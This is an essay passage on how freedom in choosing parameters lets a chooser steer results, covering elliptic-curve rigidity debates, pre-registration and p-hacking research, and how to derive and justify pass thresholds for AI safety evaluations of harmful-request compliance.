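A rule with no hash function and no constants seems harder to manipulate. Black, Bos and colleagues, from Microsoft, NXP and Google, proposed one such rule in *Rigid Parameter Generation for Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2014). They start with a prime and take the coefficient with the smallest absolute value that meets their security criteria. They describe the algorithm as free of hidden parameters, randomness and other opportunities for manipulation.

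Two people who run this algorithm on the same prime will get the same curve. But someone has to choose the prime and the criteria first. Bernstein and colleagues counted the choices that a person could defend in a proposal of this type:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Security level | 4 |
| Size of the prime | 8 |
| Form of the prime | 8 |
| Remainder when the prime is divided by 4 | 2 |
| Meaning of "smallest" | 2 |
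| Form of the curve and limits on its number of points | 24 |
| Requirement for the twist | 3 |
| Prime first or coefficient first | 2 |
| Number of points above or below the prime | 2 |

Multiplying the options gives 294,912 combinations. Some of the reasons are strained, such as making the prime three bits shorter because each step of an attack takes at least three bit operations. But even if the public rejected nine out of ten combinations, more than 29,000 would remain.

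Requiring the fastest possible curve reduces the number of possible curves much further. A proposer then has to beat Curve25519 in public speed tests, and few primes are fast enough. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 80 primes and 12 sets of security criteria would remain, which gives fewer than 960 curves.

The selection formula turns these counts into chances of success, if each curve is independently weak with the stated probability:

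| Type of rule | Curves available to the chooser | Chance that one has a 1-in-100,000 weakness | Chance that one has a 1-in-a-million weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainpool-style constants | About 1,050,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| Microsoft-style "smallest" curve | 294,912 | 95% | 26% |
| Fastest curve | Fewer than 960 | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that Brainpool-style rules let an attacker target a one-in-a-million weakness, and Microsoft-style rules a one-in-a-hundred-thousand weakness. The Brainpool figure could understate the risk, because they kept the prime fixed. They estimate that varying the prime too would allow more than 2^30 (about a billion) Brainpool-style procedures.

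A good reason for a choice therefore offers little protection if the author could have given equally good reasons for thousands of others. The reason for using cos(1) is as sound as Brainpool's reason for using e, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. To judge how much the author could have steered the result, the reader also has to imagine the procedures the author did not publish. Bernstein and colleagues report, from experience rather than an experiment, that people find this very hard, typically notice only a few of the choices, and cannot believe that the total could reach a million. Someone reading a carefully argued safety evaluation with 120 possible versions, like the one in the previous section, would face the same difficulty.

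### A published procedure that nobody had checked

Readers can check a rigid process only by running it. Bernstein and colleagues, writing as the BADA55 Research Team (2015), implemented the procedure in Brainpool's standard and compared its output with Brainpool's published curves. The procedure produced the 512-bit curve but none of the smaller ones.

A later Brainpool document contains a slightly different procedure that does generate all the curves. Brainpool added it after a reader, Hal Finney, asked for one. Neither the document nor Brainpool's website mentions the discrepancy. The research team concluded that apparently nobody had tried to verify the curves against the standard in the ten years since it was published.

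Bernstein and Lange had noticed another oddity in 2013. In most Brainpool curves, part of one supposedly pseudorandom coefficient reappears in the other. In the 256-bit curve, the two share 24 hexadecimal digits in a row because the procedure fed the same input to the hash function twice. Johannes Merkle, who worked on the Brainpool documents, called this "unfortunate". Neither fault shows that anyone rigged the curves, but both remained in a standard promoted mainly as verifiable.

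### Rigid or random?

Some cryptographers prefer a random-looking curve to one with the smallest possible coefficients. Cryptographers debated this preference in January 2014 on the mailing list of the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), which advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. Ladd (2014) quotes much of the exchange in *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*.

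Dan Brown of Certicom argued that pseudorandom curves resist secret attacks better than rigid ones. Suppose a fraction p of curves is secretly weak. A curve generated by hashing a rigid seed is then weak with probability p, provided the hash is unrelated to the weakness. No similar calculation is possible for a curve with small coefficients, because an unknown attack might work particularly well on small coefficients. Brown accepted that small coefficients would help persuade others that he had not searched for a weak curve, but he doubted that they make the curve less likely to be weak.

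Alyssa Rowan replied that if nobody knows anything about a hypothetical attack, nobody can say which curves it affects. She preferred a well-explained curve that resists all known attacks to "rolling the dice". One of Brainpool's 256-bit curves, for example, came from a documented pseudorandom process, yet its twist was so weak that an attack on it would take only about 2^44 steps. Rowan attributed this to bad luck. The weakness matters only when software fails to check the points it receives.

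SafeCurves supports Rowan's position with examples in which random choices are less secure. For genus-3 curves, a more complicated family, known attacks seriously weaken random members but do not apply to a special subset. Even ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography depends on unusual curves, because random ones are much less secure. These examples do not refute Brown's argument about unknown attacks, because he was comparing curves that had already passed the known tests.

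Brown and Rowan were partly answering different questions. Brown asked how likely a curve is to be weak by chance, and a hashed seed gives a clear answer if its assumptions hold. Rigidity limits how far a dishonest chooser can increase that chance. A process can do both by hashing a seed that its author had almost no freedom to choose, as Brainpool attempted to do.

Participants in the same discussion also considered using many curves. David McGrew pointed out that an attacker can spread the work of an attack over everyone who uses the same curve, so some users may want to avoid popular ones. Ladd objected that the first key still takes as long to break and only the later ones take less work.

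A year later, in *How rigid is rigid enough?*, Gil (2015) asked the same mailing list whether even a fully explained process leaves too much freedom. He looked for curves stronger than Curve25519 and counted 22 plausible fast primes and six reasonable ways to choose the remaining parameters. That makes 132 curves, although he gave the total as about 138. He then looked for an important property that was roughly that rare and found resistance to attacks on the twist, which only about one in 50 curves of a common type has at these sizes.

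Someone who understood twist attacks before other cryptographers did could have used 132 options to control whether a standard curve resisted them. If each option independently had a one-in-50 chance of having a property like this, there would be a 93% chance that at least one had it. Gil concluded that rigidity is good, but that nobody knows whether it is enough to stop an adversary from selecting a curve with a chosen property. He hoped the question would end disputes over whose curves were more rigid.

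### Curves from public lotteries

Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015), in *Trap Me If You Can*, proposed using public lotteries to take the seed out of the chooser's hands. Baignères (2016), in *The importance of rigidity in cryptographic standards*, sets out the order of events:

1. Designers publish the security criteria and a fixed procedure that turns any seed into a curve.
2. The standards body commits to a list of future lottery draws and to a method for converting the results into a seed.
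3. The lotteries take place.
4. Anyone can collect the published results and generate the curve.

A draw of six balls from 49 has about 14 million possible outcomes, which gives nearly 24 bits of randomness. Baignères estimates that lotteries around the world provide about 5,000 bits a week, far more than a curve needs. After a trial run with draws from October 2015, CryptoExperts planned to commit to the design and the draws for its "Million Dollar Curve" in January 2016.

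Fixing the method before the lottery draws prevents the search that produced the BADA55 curves. A standards body could still choose among a million ways to turn lottery results into a curve, but it could not know which curve each would produce. The designers could still influence the outcome by writing security criteria that favour a weak type of curve.

Bernstein objected to using lotteries as the source of randomness. In the mailing-list thread *Million Dollar Curve*, he pointed to Hot Lotto, a US lottery in which an insider had tampered with the computer that generated the winning numbers. The insider won $14.3 million and was caught only because he had bought the ticket himself. Bernstein argued that a serious attacker could quietly manipulate the last few lotteries on the list at little cost. An attacker who controls the last draw and already knows the others can try each possible result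 and pick one that leads to a weak curve.

Others doubted that anyone needed the scheme. Pintér (2016) wrote in the same thread that it solved "a nonexistent problem", because curves with verifiable parameters already existed. In an exchange that Bernstein (2016) archived, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson asked what lotteries added. Tancrède Lepoint, who co-designed the scheme, answered that they provide diversity and separate the design from the random seed. Maxwell (2016) thought there were better schemes than lotteries, but his favourite also began by fixing exactly how the randomness would be used, in a document with a published hash.

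Baignères found faults in all the other sources he considered. Weather is somewhat predictable a few days ahead, a rich attacker might move stock prices, and users can delete the Twitter posts that a rival scheme relied on. He found both the rival scheme and his own convincing, but conceded that no source would satisfy everyone.

### A rigid choice can still be unsafe

Rigidity limits how far someone can steer a choice, but it does not show that the chosen value is safe. For example, the SafeCurves table rates an "anomalous" curve, whose number of points equals its prime, as fully rigid because it follows the most concise published method with the smallest suitable prime. But a known attack makes every curve of this type easy to break.

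P-256's unexplained seed left the NSA room to search for a weak curve, but that does not show that the curve is weak. Likewise, a safety threshold that an evaluator picked without giving a reason may still be sensible.

Rigidity reduces only the added risk from a dishonest chooser, so security against known attacks has to be tested separately. Bernstein and colleagues know of no proposal that leaves just one possible curve, so some of that risk remains. Auerbach and colleagues instead design encryption methods that stay secure even if an adversary chooses the shared parameters, or that need no shared parameters.

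### Four ways to set a pass threshold

The four levels also describe different ways to set a pass threshold. In the invented evaluation with 299 harmful requests, they could look like this:

| Level | Example curve | How the evaluator sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trivially manipulatable | FRP256v1 | Announces that up to seven compliances are allowed and gives no reason |
| Manipulatable | NIST P-256 | Uses the average compliance rate of some older models, without explaining why those models |
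| Somewhat rigid | Brainpool | Requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, without explaining the two figures |
| Fully rigid | Curve25519 | Calculates the threshold from a stated limit on harm and expected use, and explains every step |

The second row works like a hashed seed. Anyone can recalculate the average and confirm that it matches the threshold, but the evaluator may have tried other groups of models first. Ten older models can form 1,023 groups, and a group of unusually unsafe models would give a lenient threshold.

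The 95% and 1% in the third row are round numbers, familiar like pi and e. An evaluator could as easily have used 90% or 99% confidence and a limit of 0.5% or 2%. With the original values, that makes nine combinations, far fewer than 1,023, but some are much easier to pass than others.

For the last row, suppose a developer expects 10,000 harmful requests a month and decides to tolerate at most 100 harmful answers. The highest acceptable compliance rate is then 1%. The evaluator also has to justify how much confidence to require that the true rate is below 1%. Readers who accept these inputs can derive the threshold from them.

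A pass threshold differs from a curve's seed because readers can see which direction favors the model. Allowing more compliances always makes a pass more likely, so an evaluator who allows none has not loosened the threshold to help the model, even if they give no reason for the choice. Outsiders cannot tell which curves a secret attack would affect, so they cannot tell which way someone might have steered an unexplained seed. Other evaluation parameters, such as the wording of the judge's instructions, are more like seeds, because readers usually cannot predict which way they will move the result.

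The larger difference is in the criteria. SafeCurves accepts that even a fully rigid process leaves its author free to choose the security and efficiency criteria, but expects public research to lead people to agree on them. This has partly happened. The major standards all exclude certain known weaknesses, the CFRG appeared to agree in favour of secure twists, and programmers can measure which curve is fastest. People still disagree about some criteria, such as how far the number of points may differ from a prime.

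Research can help with thresholds too, for instance by measuring how much damage a harmful answer does or how many harmful requests a model receives. But a limit of 100 harmful answers a month also depends on how people weigh that damage against the model's benefits, and on who suffers the harm. Two evaluators could agree on every measurement and still choose limits of 100 and 10, and both limits would count as fully rigid if the evaluators explained every step.

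## Pre-registration in empirical research

Cryptographers try to limit how many options a standard's author has. Empirical researchers can rarely do that, because most studies involve dozens of reasonable choices, but they can pre-register their choices so that readers can compare the plan with the finished paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) specify in *Comparing dream to reality* that the plan belongs in a public, third-party repository.

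The worry behind pre-registration goes back at least to 1956, when the psychologist de Groot wrote about "trying and selecting" associations, as Gelman and Loken point out. Registration became routine for large drug trials in the early 2000s. Psychologists took it up about a decade later, after three researchers in the field used ordinary methods to support an impossible claim.

### An impossible result from ordinary methods

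Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, had students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After the researchers adjusted for the fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the song has no effect, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

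The first version of the report used real students and correct numbers but left a lot out. Simmons and his co-authors had tested 34 students, not the 20 first reported, and a third group had heard a children's song. They had asked ten other questions, including how old the students felt and which quarterback had won an award. They had also analysed the data after every ten or so participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.33).

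To find out how much such freedom matters in general, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each situation. A researcher who plans one analysis should get a false positive in 5% of such experiments.

| What the researcher is free to choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
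| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra people | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who used these freedoms only one at a time would get a false positive in at most 41.5% of experiments, the sum of the first four rates. The rate for all four is higher because a researcher can also combine them, such as by switching to the second outcome and dropping a condition in the same analysis.

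Deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results is enough to produce many false positives. A researcher who starts with ten people per group and runs a test each time one person is added to each group, up to 50 per group, finds a false effect 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop in this way.

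Simmons and his co-authors proposed disclosure as the remedy. Researchers would set the stopping rule before collecting data, report every variable and condition, and give the results with and without any exclusions and adjustments. The proposal assumed that most researchers are honest, and Simmons and his co-authors conceded that disclosure would not stop deliberate deception or reveal unpublished experiments. Readers would also have to take the researchers' word that they set the stopping rule before collecting data.

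Even honest researchers may not be able to say reliably whether they chose their analysis in advance. Gelman and Loken compare two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy, who studied clothing colour, treated days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with the rest of the cycle. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the remaining days. Both teams found significant results. Beall and Tracy responded to criticism by saying they had chosen their days in advance, following standard practice in the field. Gelman and Loken reply that if the other days had not fitted the theory, the same researchers could have followed Durante's practice instead and still felt that they were following the literature. Neither team had registered an analysis plan that could settle the matter.

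### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Gelman and Loken's argument concerns analyses a researcher might have run if the data had been different. Many-analyst studies, in which several teams use the same data to answer the same question, show some of those alternatives.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Their data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and all the referees those players had met in their careers, for a total of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question judged skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. Twenty-nine teams then analysed the data as they thought best, commented on each other's methods and submitted a final answer.

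The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained why their results differed.

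The wording of the question probably explains part of the spread. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) reports that critics found it so vague that some analysts estimated a simple association while others tried to isolate racial bias. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another many-analyst study from 2025, cites a reanalysis by sociologists who identified four readings of the question. A plan that fixes the statistics but leaves the question vague would therefore still leave room for tuning. "Does the model comply with harmful requests?" is just as vague, since it could refer to one attempt at each request or to the worst result from ten attempts.

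Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger version with 73 teams, who tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They reported effects ranging from large negative to large positive, and the recorded differences in method explained very little of the variation. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, examined the same estimates and disagreed that the effects varied so widely. They found that 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and 58% not significant, but 90% of the standardised values lay between −0.037 and 0.037. On this reading, nearly all the teams found an effect close to zero but differed on whether it passed the cut-off for statistical significance.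 A pass threshold in a safety evaluation can separate similar results in the same way, so a small freedom in scoring matters most when the model's score is close to the threshold.

The broadest evidence comes from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczél, Szászi and colleagues, 2026), in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each of 100 claims, one per published study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a narrow tolerance, and 57% did within a tolerance four times as wide. Still, 74% led to the same conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. These claims are much more varied than the single question about football that Silberzahn's teams analysed, so 74% is a better guess at how often reanalysis would support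 a typical published claim than the split among those teams.

Analysts in such studies have little reason to want a particular answer, so most of the spread probably comes from honest differences in judgement. Someone who did want one could pick from the same range. Pre-registration ties that person to one analysis before the results exist. It doesn't make the other 28 analyses agree, so some researchers run many defensible analyses and publish them all.

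### What a plan contains and how readers check it

A plan for the Beatles experiment would have had to close each of the gaps that its authors exploited. It would state:

- the hypothesis, including its direction (the song makes people younger)
- the outcome (age calculated from date of birth, and not how old people feel)
- the conditions and which of them the researchers will compare
- the number of participants, or the rule for stopping
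- the reasons for excluding anyone
- the statistical test, with any adjustment such as the father's age
- the result that would count for or against the hypothesis

Pre-registered plans need detail because ordinary phrases can be interpreted in many ways. In about 30 psychology articles on reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found six different definitions of a response that was "too fast" (such as under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds) and twelve of one that was "too slow". A plan to "exclude responses that are too fast or too slow" would therefore allow 72 combinations (about six bits of freedom), and all of them have precedents in the literature.

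Researchers deposit the plan in a repository they do not control. Medical researchers mostly use ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Economists have a registry for field experiments, and psychologists often use the Open Science Framework. The repository dates and preserves the plan, so researchers cannot quietly replace it after the results come in.

To check a paper, a reader compares it with the plan item by item. The reader checks whether the planned main outcome became secondary or disappeared, and whether the paper presents an outcome missing from the plan as if it had been predicted. The reader also checks whether the sample size, exclusions or test changed and, if so, whether the paper discloses this. The comparison takes time, and few readers do it unprompted.

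Researchers sometimes have good reason to deviate from a pre-registered plan. Equipment can break, or a planned test can turn out not to suit the data. FORRT, a network that promotes training in open research, advises that deviations are not wrong in principle, as long as researchers list every change and explain how it affected the results. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* follows this advice with a three-page list of deviations in its supplement and a summary in the paper.

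The date stamp on a pre-registered plan cannot show what data the researchers had already seen. Gelman and Loken consider pre-registration close to meaningless for their own work on elections and public opinion, because they and many others have analysed the same public data for years. They also say that their most important hypotheses came from looking at data and could not have been written down first. Where new data are easy to collect, they recommend exploring freely in one experiment and then confirming the finding in another with a registered plan. Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this with a striking result on political attitudes and perception. Their second experiment had a 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate was right, but it did not detect it (p = 0.59).

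### Registration, pre-analysis plans and Registered Reports

People use "pre-registration" for three arrangements that fix very different amounts.

| Form | What the authors fix in advance | Who judges the plan before the results |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Purpose, design, who can take part, primary and secondary outcomes | Nobody judges its scientific merit |
| Pre-analysis plan | Also the exact variables, exclusions and statistical models | Usually nobody |
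| Registered Report | Also the research question and the reasons for each choice | Expert reviewers for a journal |

Trial registration is the oldest form of pre-registration. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov for studies of treatments for serious diseases, and soon after 2001 many leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. An entry names the primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the trial succeeded, but it need not include the analysis plan. Two researchers who registered "blood pressure" could still measure it at different times, exclude different patients and adjust for different variables.

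Economists who run experiments often add a pre-analysis plan that supplies the detail missing from the registration. Some write the full analysis code and test it on made-up data.

With a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better measure while the researchers can still change it. If the journal is satisfied, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the plan. A positive result then doesn't improve their chance of publication. FORRT describes a variant called Peer Community in Registered Reports, where a community of researchers reviews the papers and participating journals can publish an accepted paper without another editorial round.

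A Registered Report is also the only one of these arrangements in which an outsider routinely judges the reasons for a choice before anyone knows the results. A reviewer would ask an evaluator who planned to allow seven compliances to justify that number.

### Results before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from steering their studies towards positive results, positive results should become rarer. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) checked this against 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and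 all the later ones had.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome after seeing the data, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have claimed success, about the same rate as before 2000. The exact figure depends on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their original primary outcome.

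The comparison is observational, and Kaplan and Irvin say that it cannot establish a cause. They reject the explanation that later trials tested treatments against stronger alternatives, because about the same share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). But routine heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become directly involved in designing most of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if it registered at any time before publication. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding between 1991 and 1996, before the law that created the registry, so they must have registered after they began, though possibly before anyone saw the results.

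*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009), however, found that among published trials of new cancer drugs, registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones, even after adjustment for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This comparison is also observational, and the paper suggests that companies may have been quicker to register the trials they expected to go well.

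The largest reported contrast is between Registered Reports and standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and in a random sample of 152 standard papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers.

Some arithmetic shows how odd the 96% is. Let *t* be the share of hypotheses that are true and *w* the power of the studies, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. With a 5% false-positive rate, the expected share of positive results is

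*tw* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, they would need 96% power to get 96% positive results. With 80% power, a common target, they would get at most 80%. A share of 44% could result from 80% power if about half the hypotheses were true. Selective publication, flexible analysis or both must account for much of the standard papers' high share of positive results.

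It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the Registered Report format, because the 223 papers were not randomly assigned to a format. Researchers may prefer a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis, such as when repeating someone else's surprising experiment, and doubtful hypotheses fail more often under any format. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less bias is a plausible factor. The format does not seem to lower quality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable standard papers on 19 criteria. They rated the two groups about equally for novelty and the Registered Reports much higher for rigour, and the standard papers did not score higher on any criterion.

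Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's promise to publish, has a weaker record. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of pre-registered psychology papers and 79% of others, but their pre-registered group included Registered Reports. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had earned a pre-registration badge or prize with similar studies that had not pre-registered and, contrary to its hypotheses, found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the pre-registered group. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included a power calculation. Writing a plan may make researchers think about sample size even when it doesn't change how often they get positive results, though careful researchers may also be more likely to pre-register.

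Economists have evidence on why the results vary. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it works, makes results pile up just past the cut-off for significance. The paper finds no meaningful difference in the distribution of test statistics between registered and unregistered trials, but significantly less sign of p-hacking in trials with a complete pre-analysis plan. Although the trials were randomised, this comparison is observational because researchers chose whether to write a plan. The finding still fits the logic of the 72 definitions of an outlier, since registering only a title and an outcome leaves open most of the choices that a full plan would fix.

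None of this has yet made published findings dependable. Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate claims from 164 social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018, using large samples and methods that reviewers had approved beforehand. About 49% of the papers replicated. Possible reasons for the failures include tuning, chance, and real differences between the original and new participants.

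### Switched outcomes and a retraction

Pre-registration works only if someone compares the plan with the paper. The COMPare project, led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre, did this for 67 trials as they appeared in five top medical journals. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) found that 58 of the trials had failed to report planned outcomes properly or had added new ones without saying so. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and they published 23 of the letters. All five journals had publicly endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid both practices.

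Psychologists have done no better. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 pre-registrations with the articles that followed. Of the studies, 52% omitted a registered hypothesis, 57% added an unregistered one, and 18% changed the predicted direction of an effect. Reversing a prediction is the hardest of these changes to excuse, because it can turn a failed hypothesis into a confirmed one.

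Claesen and colleagues examined 27 early studies that carried a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans entirely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Most of the deviations concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis. Claesen and colleagues worry that readers who see the badge and don't open the plan will assume the study followed it, though they don't consider deviations wrong in themselves.

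The best-known failure involved advocates of pre-registration. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had each tried to discover new effects and then replicate their own and each other's findings, using large samples and registered plans. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, credited this to rigorous methods, and stated that they had pre-registered all the analyses.

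Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer read the plans and found this was not true. The laboratories had registered the individual experiments, but nobody had registered the analysis behind the headline figure. The project had originally set out to study the tendency of effects to shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the false statement about pre-registration, along with outcome measures that the authors had chosen with knowledge of the data. All the authors accepted the retraction because of the false statement but disputed the other criticisms.

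The case shows that a claim about combined results can go unregistered even when each individual study has a plan. A developer could pre-register each of twenty safety tests correctly and then decide, after seeing the results, which of them to combine into an overall verdict. The critics could detect the problem in Protzko's paper only because dated plans were publicly available.

### Weak theories and severe tests

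Some critics think pre-registration addresses the wrong problem even when researchers follow it perfectly. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is informative only if the hypothesis follows closely from a theory. If a theory is so loose that it could have predicted the opposite result just as easily, the test provides little evidence about the theory, however early the researchers wrote down their prediction. A good theory constrains its predictions, and readers can check them against the theory without knowing when they were written down. Szollosi and colleagues see no reason to expect pre-registration to improve theories, and fear that it may replace thinking.

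In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue on statistical grounds that pre-registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for sound inference. Whether an inference is valid depends on the model's assumptions and on whether the calculation accounts for how the researcher used the data. An analysis that someone chose after looking at the data can be valid if the calculation accounts for this, and a registered analysis is invalid if it rests on a wrong model.

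*Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (2025) criticises psychologists for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. A group's average can change even when most of its members do not, so a researcher could pre-register a comparison of averages, carry it out faithfully and still be wrong about what most people do. The paper recommends counting how many individuals show the behaviour, and treats 80% as enough to say that most people do.

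Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, argues that the purpose of pre-registration is to let others judge how severely a researcher tested a claim, and accepts that pre-registering does not make a study good. A test is severe if it would probably have gone against the claim had the claim been false. Severity depends on what the researcher would have done with other results, and a finished paper seldom includes this.

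In the evaluation with 299 harmful requests, drawing up to five samples and reporting the best raised the false-pass rate from 5% to 22%. An evaluator who was prepared to redraw publishes the same result, no compliance in 299 requests, as one who would have reported the first sample regardless. A reader could tell the two apart only from a plan written before the test. Devezer and colleagues are right that someone could correct for the redrawing by calculation, but that person would first need to know about it.

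The critics' point still holds in the same example, because a judge that misses half the harmful answers damages the result about as much as the extra samples do. An evaluator could register that judge months ahead and follow the plan exactly. Pre-registration would expose the extra samples, but the bad judge would remain unless a reviewer read the plan and asked for evidence that the judge was accurate.

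The two sides therefore disagree less about what pre-registration can do than about what most needs fixing. Szollosi and colleagues think that psychology's main trouble is weak theory, and that registration takes effort away from improving it. Lakens wants readers to be able to see whether a prediction could have failed. Being able to check that the parameters were set before the results were known matters more in safety evaluations than among disinterested researchers, because a developer may have a large financial interest in a pass. Even with pre-registration, the evaluator still has to explain why the limit should be a compliance rate of 1%, rather than 0.1% or 5%.

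## Where a pass threshold can come from

Evaluators can justify a pass threshold in four main ways. They can work out how much harm to tolerate, compare the model with human experts or an earlier model, have a panel set the threshold by a fixed procedure, or adopt a number that others have used. Drug trials and professional exams have long used such thresholds, and some were too lenient even though they were set early and defended well.

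### From a tolerated rate of harm to 299 requests

The most direct way to set a pass threshold is to start from a limit on harm, like the 100 harmful answers a month that led to the 1% compliance rate. But a test covers only a sample of the model's answers, so the evaluator also has to decide how often a model at that limit may pass by luck. In the invented example, the evaluator allows 5%.

If the answers are independent, a model that complies 1% of the time refuses *n* requests in a row with probability 0.99^n. The evaluator therefore needs the smallest *n* for which

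0.99^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so the test needs 299 requests, and a model passes only if it complies with none of them. Models with higher compliance rates pass less often, so any model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The chance that a model which passed is unsafe depends on which models the evaluator tests as well as on the 5%, though people can easily misread the 5% as that chance. Suppose every model complies either 1% or 0.1% of the time. If half of them comply 1% of the time, those models make up about 6% of the ones that pass. If nine in ten do, they make up 38%.

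Larger tests can allow some compliances and still give the same protection:

| Requests | Compliances allowed | Model at 1% passes | Model at 0.1% fails | Model at 0.5% fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% | 78% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% | 68% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 3% | 61% |

The last two columns show the opposite error, failing a model that is within the limit. Allowing two compliances in 628 requests nearly eliminates this error for a model at a tenth of the limit, but it takes about twice as many requests as allowing none. A model at half the limit still usually fails each of the three tests, so a developer who wants to pass reliably needs a model with a compliance rate well below 1%.

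The rule must fix the number of requests and the threshold together. If two compliances are allowed, a model at the limit passes 5% of the time with 628 requests but 42% of the time with 299. An evaluator could also start with 299 requests and extend the test to 473 after one compliance and to 628 after a second. A model at the limit would pass each stage alone 5% of the time, but it passes the whole sequence 9% of the time. An evaluator who wants the option to extend has to write it into the plan and calculate the error rate for the whole sequence.

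The 5% itself needs a reason too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required strength of evidence from costs. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model becomes the better choice once the odds fall to 1/*L*, so a clean result has to multiply them by

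τ = 1/(*LO*)

or less. If an unsafe release costs 100 times as much as a delay and the odds start even, τ is 0.01.

Kaur then compares a harm rate *p* with half that rate. A clean result on *n* items multiplies the odds of *p* against *p*/2 by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^n. With *p* at 1%, bringing this factor down to 0.01 takes 915 items. A clean result on 299 requests reduces the odds only by a factor of about 4.5, because a model at 0.5% would also rarely produce one. An evaluator can still tune *L* and *O*. For example, lowering *L* from 100 to 10 reduces the number of items needed to 458. But readers can argue about the relative loss from an unsafe release more easily than about a bare 5%.

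### Harms too rare to certify

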